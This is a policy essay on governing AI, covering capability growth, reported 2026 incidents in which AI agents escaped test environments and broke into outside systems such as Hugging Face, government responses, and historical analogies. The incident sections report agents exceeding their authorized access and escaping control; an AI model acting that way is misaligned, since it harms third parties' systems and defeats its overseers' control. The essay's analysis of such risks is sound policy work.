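METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

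At a House of Representatives hearing on 2 December, the Republican Eric Burlison asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology looked entirely different by then (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). If AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, doubles every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years, from 16 hours (two days' work) to about half a year's work, and 512-fold in three years, to about four years' work. At the slower pace of 2019–2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months, it would reach one month's work after two years and three months' work after three.

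These projections are uncertain. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 cut some recent values by up to 20 per cent. Most of its tasks involve software and have a clear right answer, unlike much office work. Few employers would leave a long job to a system that fails half the time. Another measure, Epoch AI's index of many tests, has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024.

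Tests also quickly become too easy for new models. In July 2025 the best AI model solved about 5 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. A law that based its limit on a test score could therefore be out of date within 14 months.

Burlison's objection is strongest against detailed technical rules written into a statute, and much weaker against a duty to report serious incidents or give outside evaluators access, because neither duty depends on what the latest model can do. Legislators can also leave the details to a body that revises them often. NIH changed its guidelines about every three months once it had some experience, which would be fast enough even for AI.

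### Does it take a disaster?

Many people believe that governments restrain a technology only after it has visibly hurt people. Hiroshima supports this view, since governments were discussing international control of atomic energy within months of the bombing. So does the ozone hole, which became known little more than two years before the Montreal conference.

The United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. When delegates signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. The hole probably had more effect on the 1990 decision to phase out CFCs, because its cause was clear by then.

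Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay published by a research centre at RWTH Aachen University, she writes that several people who shaped early nuclear policy doubted that anyone could stop the spread, and that it took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority. Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for that authority was also meant to make nuclear technology respectable and to secure American leadership. Governments adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

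The dates support her, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 25 years after Hiroshima. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* attributes the eventual cooperation to a series of security incidents and near-misses. The best example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which killed very few people but badly frightened leaders on both sides. They agreed on a direct communications link eight months later and signed the test ban in August 1963. Their diplomats had been discussing a ban since 1958, so much of the negotiating was already done.

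The same article notes that nuclear accidents continued despite regulation, and concludes that neither regulation nor international cooperation would improve AI safety much. That conclusion is premature, because the number of accidents under the rules doesn't show how many there would have been without them.

Visible harm is neither necessary for control nor enough to produce it. Biologists stopped their recombinant DNA experiments, and NIH wrote its guidelines, before anyone had been hurt. Climate change has done visible damage for decades, but countries have not agreed to binding cuts in carbon dioxide on the scale that scientists sought. Harm does most to bring about control when it comes suddenly, has an obvious cause and has a remedy that people can afford. Climate damage arrives slowly, and any single flood or heatwave might have happened anyway.

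### The AI incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents had got out of the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. SGGP's Vietnamese report *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets.

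Other cases soon emerged. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. In September the public learned that an OpenAI model had got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Johnson reports that by December the House Oversight Committee was hearing evidence about hacks by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others.

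The full number of incidents is unclear. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI alone. His lawsuit alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but made only 27 of the cases public. No court has ruled on these claims.

The known harm is modest. Outsiders' data was exposed, and the victims had to investigate and repair their systems, but nobody is known to have been injured. People can also blame AI for trouble it didn't cause. In *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), two senators cite a rogue AI that disrupted banking as one reason for urgent action. The day before their letter, the head of homeland security had said that ageing computers, not cyberattacks, caused a recent run of technical failures.

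### What governments did

The quickest responses used powers that officials already had. On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 states demanded an explanation from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and said it was reckless to keep testing after noticing the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into several AI companies.

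Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to declare the company's practices a public nuisance, order it to change them and make it give up the profits, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, says the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only the requests. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, or about $2 billion for one with sales of $70 billion.

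Existing laws fit these cases badly. The main American hacking statute requires intent to enter a computer without permission, and in many of the incidents no one had asked for that. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. Hardwareluxx reports that many specialists therefore doubt the Act covers the escapes, though one Commission official thinks it could if an escaped model affected the European market.

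The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord with four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

- controls during training and use, partly to stop models from entering outside systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
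- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to appoint the internal team and outside auditor by the end of the year. They also promised to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

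If they keep to these dates, the standards will exist about six months after OpenAI's announcement, sooner than any rule in the table. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and a developer that hasn't signed has promised nothing. The FTC could give the accord some legal force, because it has long treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. It could then punish a company for claiming controls it didn't have, but not for openly withdrawing from the accord.

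Binding American rules come mainly from the states. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's announcement, moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products now start in August 2028. Legislators had agreed on the delay before the incident, and duties on employers who use AI would probably not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face.

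Congress was still holding hearings and drafting bills in early December. In September, a Democrat and a Republican had proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). The SAFE AI Act, which members of both parties had outlined, would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks or face civil penalties. Another bill would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). The board could recommend changes but not impose them.

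The elections of 3 November 2026 made an AI law more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to pass one. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators.

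### Which warnings produce rules

The 2013 case for hope included a prediction that AI would give visible warning, and it has. It is less certain that leaders will do enough about it. The incidents led to inquiries within weeks and to two companies pausing some training, but they had not led to a binding federal rule by early December.

People disagree about what went wrong, which makes it harder to agree on a remedy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told the House committee that people had designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. He thinks the law should hold those operators to a standard of reasonable care. METR has also said that companies deliberately lowered some safeguards for the tests. If these human decisions explain most of what happened, better-run tests would solve most of the problem. But the agents still did something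 their operators had not asked for, and a more capable model may do so even in a well-run test.

The lack of serious harm so far is weak evidence that the risk of an AI disaster is low. NIH loosened its rules after millions of altered organisms had hurt nobody, and an AI company could make a similar argument from 80 incidents without a disaster. But if one escape in 100 led to a disaster, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 escapes without one. That record makes a rate above roughly one in 27 unlikely, but it is little evidence against lower rates. It is even weaker evidence about future models because models, unlike K-12 bacteria, become more capable each year.

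An industry sometimes acts on a warning because one member's mistake could ruin the rest. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, argues that AI companies face this risk and could learn from nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979 without any proven injury. By the end of the year, the owners of American nuclear plants had set up an institute to inspect one another, because a federal regulator could shut plants and they feared that a second accident would close them all. No American agency has similar power over AI companies, so for now they have less to fear from a rival's accident.

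A rule also comes sooner if someone has already drafted it. In November a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, strengthened a campaign in Congress for tighter controls on chip exports. Several bills were already written, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The scandal gave members of both parties a reason to hurry because they already wanted to limit China's access to chips, but they have no comparable agreement on how to make AI safe.

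Before the next serious incident, Congress could pass a law that lets an agency act quickly when one occurs, much as it did for CFCs a year before the ban on sprays. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk, according to Lau and colleagues. With that authority, an agency could respond to a warning in days or weeks, rather than the two or three years that Burlison expects a new rule to take. The agency would still need access to what companies test in private, because the Hugging Face attack happened before deployment.

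## What published comparisons conclude

Analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, though Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become dominant. Matthijs Maas's 2023 survey of AI metaphors, which Hatz cites, also includes the invention of fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. The choice of comparison affects which policies people want. Someone who thinks of AI as fire will expect everybody to use it and will ask for the equivalent of building codes, while someone who thinks of it as nuclear fission will want to restrict access to the raw material.

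Proposals for governing AI already follow different precedents. Vermeer, at RAND, mentions Sam Altman's call for an inspectorate like the IAEA and the Future of Life Institute's request for a pause like the one biologists observed on recombinant DNA research. He also cites a 2023 statement, published by Mozilla, that called for openness and broad access, the principles on which engineers built the Internet. In each case, the proposers may have wanted the policy first and then looked for a precedent to support it.

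### RAND's answer depends on the kind of AI

Vermeer's 2024 report compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Of the four, the Internet is the one that governments mostly left alone. The US Defense Department paid for the early research, and the National Science Foundation ran a central network until private companies took over in 1995. Engineers agreed on technical standards by circulating drafts that anyone could comment on. Their main standards body once refused a US government request to change its protocols to help with lawful surveillance.

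Vermeer thinks this may be the best that private-sector governance can achieve. It was easier because nobody at the start saw a threat to life or national security. Early designers also face a dilemma that he takes from the scholar David Collingridge. A new technology is easy to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, but changing it is expensive by the time the harm is clear.

Vermeer's account of genetic engineering continues past Asilomar to CRISPR-Cas9, a precise tool for editing genes. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to making heritable changes in human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that babies had been born from embryos he had edited in this way. Other researchers had known and had not stopped him. He went to prison for three years, but when scientists called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, many leading colleagues opposed it. Vermeer explains the difference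 from Asilomar by noting that the biologists of 1974 were a small group with a narrow question about safety, while embryo editing involved more people, more money and an ethical disagreement that no experiment could settle. AI is much closer to embryo editing in those respects.

He does not choose one model for all AI. The table gives his conditions and how far each holds in late 2026.

| Kind of AI | Suggested model | Position in late 2026 |
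|---|---|---|
| Could do serious, widespread harm; takes large resources to acquire and use; relies on physical assets that inspectors can monitor | Nuclear technology | Largely true of training frontier systems, but governments do not agree on the risk |
| Poses minimal risk | The Internet | True of many narrow tools |
| Is easy to enter and could do serious harm | Genetic engineering, with caution about copying the encryption controls | Increasingly true of open-weight models |

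Vermeer accepts that different kinds of AI may need different models, if people can keep the kinds separate. That is difficult because a single system can move from the top row to the bottom row when its developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. Reproducing a given ability also takes fewer chips each year. Controls modelled on the nuclear ones would therefore delay the spread of each new ability but could not prevent it permanently.

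The top row also lacks agreement that the danger is real, which Vermeer considers perhaps the most important condition. Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss AI's risks, but they are far from agreeing on how large those risks are.

Vermeer's advice for the bottom row is the weakest part of his report. Genetic engineering is a poor guide to restraining something cheap and dangerous, because one man with a laboratory broke the halt on embryo editing. Vermeer also classes genetic engineering as having no military use by treating biological weapons as a separate subject, although the Soviet weapons programme used the same techniques. His warning against any scheme that depends on controlling the spread of software or model weights is better supported.

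### Hatz and the uses of an imperfect comparison

Hatz reviewed only the nuclear comparison. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language work on governing AI that drew explicitly on nuclear history, then followed up the reference lists. She kept 43 works and sorted them into four problem areas, with lessons such as these:

- **Early development.** Ord argues that ideas would leak to rivals even under security like that at Los Alamos, so developers should not put off safety research until they are close to success.
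- **International security.** A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues finds that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.
- **International agreements.** Ding's 2024 study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China finds that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust, since each side may give away secrets.
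- **Domestic regulation.** Some works would make AI developers show that certain risks stay below a fixed limit, as nuclear regulators do with plant operators.

The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic, and governments can start on their proposals without a treaty. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building an international system.

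Hatz's main finding is that the nuclear comparison can help even where the technologies differ. It gives people terms for discussing strategy, such as "deterrence" and "stability", and cautionary examples of policies that failed or would not transfer to AI. It also gives them a precedent for proposing drastic measures, because officials in 1946 seriously discussed handing the nuclear industry to an international body.

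These uses require a closer similarity between the cases than she suggests. To conclude that an IAEA for AI would fail because software is hard to trace, one must first show that nuclear inspection works because uranium can be traced. A warning therefore needs the same causal link as a recommendation. Vocabulary can also carry assumptions. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, since AI is not a particular weapon, but the phrase makes falling behind sound like a military defeat. The nuclear precedent gives some support for bold proposals, but that support is limited because the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy were never adopted.

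Hatz's method may also have favoured her conclusion. She excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, and works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. A short article arguing that the comparison is useless could easily fail both tests. She does discuss such critics, but most of the 43 works she included are by people who had already decided that nuclear history was worth consulting.

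### The critique in Foreign Affairs

Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the comparison with nuclear weapons was distorting the debate on regulation. Foreign Affairs published a longer attack on the comparison in September 2026. The Azerbaijani news site Minval carried the article in Russian, and the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg summarised it.

Half of the article is about nuclear history, which it says people remember too favourably. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, backed by offers of protection and trade. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand pressure, and built it. China and France did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

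The article also attributes part of the 81 years without nuclear war to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Simple arithmetic supports the article's claim. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been about a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without one, so the record alone doesn't show whether the system was good or fairly dangerous.

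The other half of the article makes the usual objections that AI is hard to track, privately built and useful in almost every industry. It adds that no disaster like Hiroshima has turned fear of AI into political action. It argues that the escapes of 2026 are too remote from most people's lives, and have done too little damage, to sustain support for lasting controls. The article concludes that AI needs its own system, and that the world cannot wait for a disaster before building it.

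The article's history is mostly sound, though it credits Israeli air strikes with destroying Iraq's nuclear programme, when Iraq went on to pursue enrichment in secret. But this history supports the nuclear comparison as much as it weakens it. If pressure, protection and expense held countries back more than the treaty did, governments could use similar means with AI. The United States could offer an ally guaranteed access to advanced systems in return for not building its own. That would do little to restrain China, just as American pressure did not stop the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons.

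Röhrlich disputes the claim that nuclear technology had a clear line between safe and dangerous uses. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where that line was. Governments had to negotiate it, and they would have to negotiate one for AI.

Private ownership of AI is also a weaker objection to the nuclear comparison than it seems, because a law could change it. Daalder treats it as the problem to solve in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* He argues that the heads of AI companies compare their own products to weapons material, yet face almost no legal requirements. He wants governments to control AI like nuclear technology now. His argument is a good reason to regulate the companies, but it doesn't answer the critics' best point, that inspectors may be unable to find a copied file.

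Some critics would regulate AI through separate rules for each industry instead of an international system modelled on nuclear controls. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* takes this view because AI has so many uses. Such rules suit a system that reads X-rays or approves loans, but they would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were still in testing and belonged to no industry other than AI.

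Other papers keep part of the nuclear comparison or replace it with a less violent one. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* prefers nuclear winter to nuclear war as an analogy, because it expects AI to disrupt many connected systems in ways that are hard to foresee. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* proposes comparing AI with earlier information technologies instead of weapons. Both analogies fit gradual harms well but are not much help with a single system that escapes control, where the damage could be sudden.

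### Coral's case for the Human Genome Project

Coral (2024), in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, objects that the nuclear comparison encourages people who believe it to hoard access to AI and to think only about risk. She would rather see universities, national laboratories and companies around the world work together on AI's benefits, as scientists did on the Human Genome Project.

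The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003, cost roughly $3 billion and determined the order of nearly all the chemical letters in human DNA. Laboratories in six countries shared the work. From 1996 they agreed to publish new sequences within about a day, before anyone could patent them or keep them for a paper. The agreement held even after a private company set out to finish first and sell access to its data.

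But the genome scientists had to produce something useful and give it away, not restrain something dangerous. Nobody can use a published gene sequence to break into a hospital's computers. Vermeer raises a similar doubt about the Internet model. He wants its supporters to explain how openness would deal with AI's more serious risks, and he notes that rivals and adversaries may not share the Internet engineers' habits. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now invest more in less than a week than the genome project's whole budget, so a public project of that size could not compete with them at the frontier.

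Coral's idea works better if laboratories choose what to share. They could pool test methods, incident reports and fixes for software flaws while keeping dangerous model weights private. Such sharing helps each laboratory whatever the others do with the results. The genome project is a good precedent for it, but doesn't show how to stop a system that nobody should build.

### The five cases beside AI

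The table compares AI with the five historical cases on the features that helped explain their outcomes. The entries mainly describe each case as it was when governments or scientists were trying to control it.

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | Encryption | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Good for most uses | Poor in 1997, much better now | An ally's protection, for some countries | Other experiments and weakened bacteria | Weak or tappable products that customers disliked | **Disputed:** narrow or safer systems |
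| Producers | A few large companies | Every country | One country in 1945, nine now | A small field in 1974 | Over 500 foreign companies by 1999 | **Disputed:** a handful, or dozens |
| Traceable inputs | No, but factories and the gas itself are traceable | Yes, fuel | Yes, uranium and plutonium | No, but most work needed grants | No | **Disputed:** chips, for a time |
| Ease of copying | Needs a factory | Anyone can burn fuel | Easy for designs, hard for material | Easy for trained biologists | Very easy | Hard to train, very easy to copy |
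| Military value | Little | Indirect, since armies need fuel | Very high | Uncertain, but the Soviet Union pursued it | High for intelligence | **Disputed:** high, perhaps decisive |
| Visible harm | Ozone hole, after the first bans | Gradual | Two cities destroyed | None | None comparable | **Disputed:** break-ins, no known injuries |
| Does restraint pay? | Alone, for the United States | Neither alone nor jointly for the United States under Kyoto | Jointly for later limits, doubtful before 1951 | Jointly | Neither, by the late 1990s | **Disputed:** depends on the danger |

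Some disputes are about what to count. A handful of companies train frontier systems, but *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes AI development as spread over tens of firms and countries. Both counts are right, but they apply to different treaties. A treaty on the largest training runs would need far fewer signatures than one on all capable models. Nearly everyone accepts that chips are traceable today, but they disagree about how long that will matter as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

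Other disputes are about the future. Nobody yet knows how much less useful a safer system would be. People who expect AI to spread slowly through armies, as electricity did, see less military reason to race than those who expect the first superintelligence to be decisive. According to the Foreign Affairs article, incidents are too remote to move the public, while Daalder thinks events are starting to match the warnings.

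The last row is the most important dispute, and Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, adds another possibility. He thinks the prisoner's dilemma may be too hopeful a picture of AI. Rivals who face that dilemma repeatedly can learn to cooperate, as he believes the superpowers did, but AI changes too quickly for that. He prefers the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

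An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose a country expects to lose 5 if it builds advanced AI alone, 10 if both countries hold back, 30 if only its rival builds, and 60 if both race. It should build if the rival holds back, because 5 is less than 10, but hold back if the rival is certain to build, because 30 is less than 60. Each country therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never stop, and if both look determined, they may be unable to back down in time.

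The game of Chicken fits the AI race only if one country can prevent disaster by stopping alone. That might be possible where the race itself causes the danger, since a developer with no close rival has time to test its system. But if the other country's system would escape control anyway, the country that stopped would sacrifice its own program without preventing the disaster, as in the assurance game.

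### Why counting matches is a poor test

Which case in the table shares the most features with AI depends on the stage of the AI system. Four of the features show this. A frontier system in training has few producers, traceable inputs and high military value, and it is hard to copy. Nuclear weapons match it on all four, while encryption matches only on military value. After the developer publishes the weights, many people can run and alter the model, they need few traceable inputs, and copying is easy. Encryption then matches on all four, and nuclear weapons match only on military value.

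The count also gives every feature equal weight. CFCs match the AI system in training on two of the four features, since they had few producers and were hard to copy, and they come close on a third because their factories were easy to find. But they lack military value, and that difference might outweigh the similarities, because a government that fears defeat may ignore a trade penalty that worked on refrigerator makers. Ease of copying can be just as decisive, as it was with PGP.

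Some of the rows also overlap. Giving up a military advantage is part of the sacrifice that restraint requires, and a good substitute reduces that sacrifice. Both factors therefore affect the last row, so a simple count includes them twice.

Giving the features different weights would not by itself solve this. With seven features and five cases, many sets of weights would reproduce every historical result but give different results for AI. An explanation of how each control worked can rule out some of these sets, and is more useful than the score.

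Nuclear weapons show how little a score can predict. Governments failed to agree on how to control them in 1946 but had succeeded by 1970, although the material was equally traceable and the weapons' military value was high in both years. In between, governments had changed what they asked of each other, which none of the seven rows covers.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Even a sounder method would depend on which cases people compare. Vermeer says he chose his four mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. That makes sense for checking popular arguments, but it does not produce a fair sample of dangerous technologies. The five cases in the table all came up in the 2013 LessWrong discussion, where people suggested events they already knew about.

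Fame can greatly distort the record. Suppose governments had tried to control 100 dangerous technologies and succeeded with 60. If half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes became famous, people would remember 20 failures and 6 successes, and conclude that control works 23 per cent of the time instead of 60. The bias could also run the other way, if people remember successes such as the ozone treaty and forget the conferences that achieved nothing.

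Few people who argue about AI mention the successful efforts to end the use of leaded petrol and to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers. By the end of 2021, no country still sold leaded petrol for ordinary cars. Governments agreed to ban the lasers in 1995, before armies had adopted them. The lasers are a useful case because they had military value and no disaster had yet occurred, though armies had plenty of other weapons to use instead.

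A fairer method is to choose a type of control first and then include every example of it, whatever the outcome. A comparison of scientific moratoriums, for example, would include the broken halt on embryo editing as well as the biologists' pause of 1974. Together, the two cases would be much less reassuring about voluntary restraint than Asilomar is alone.
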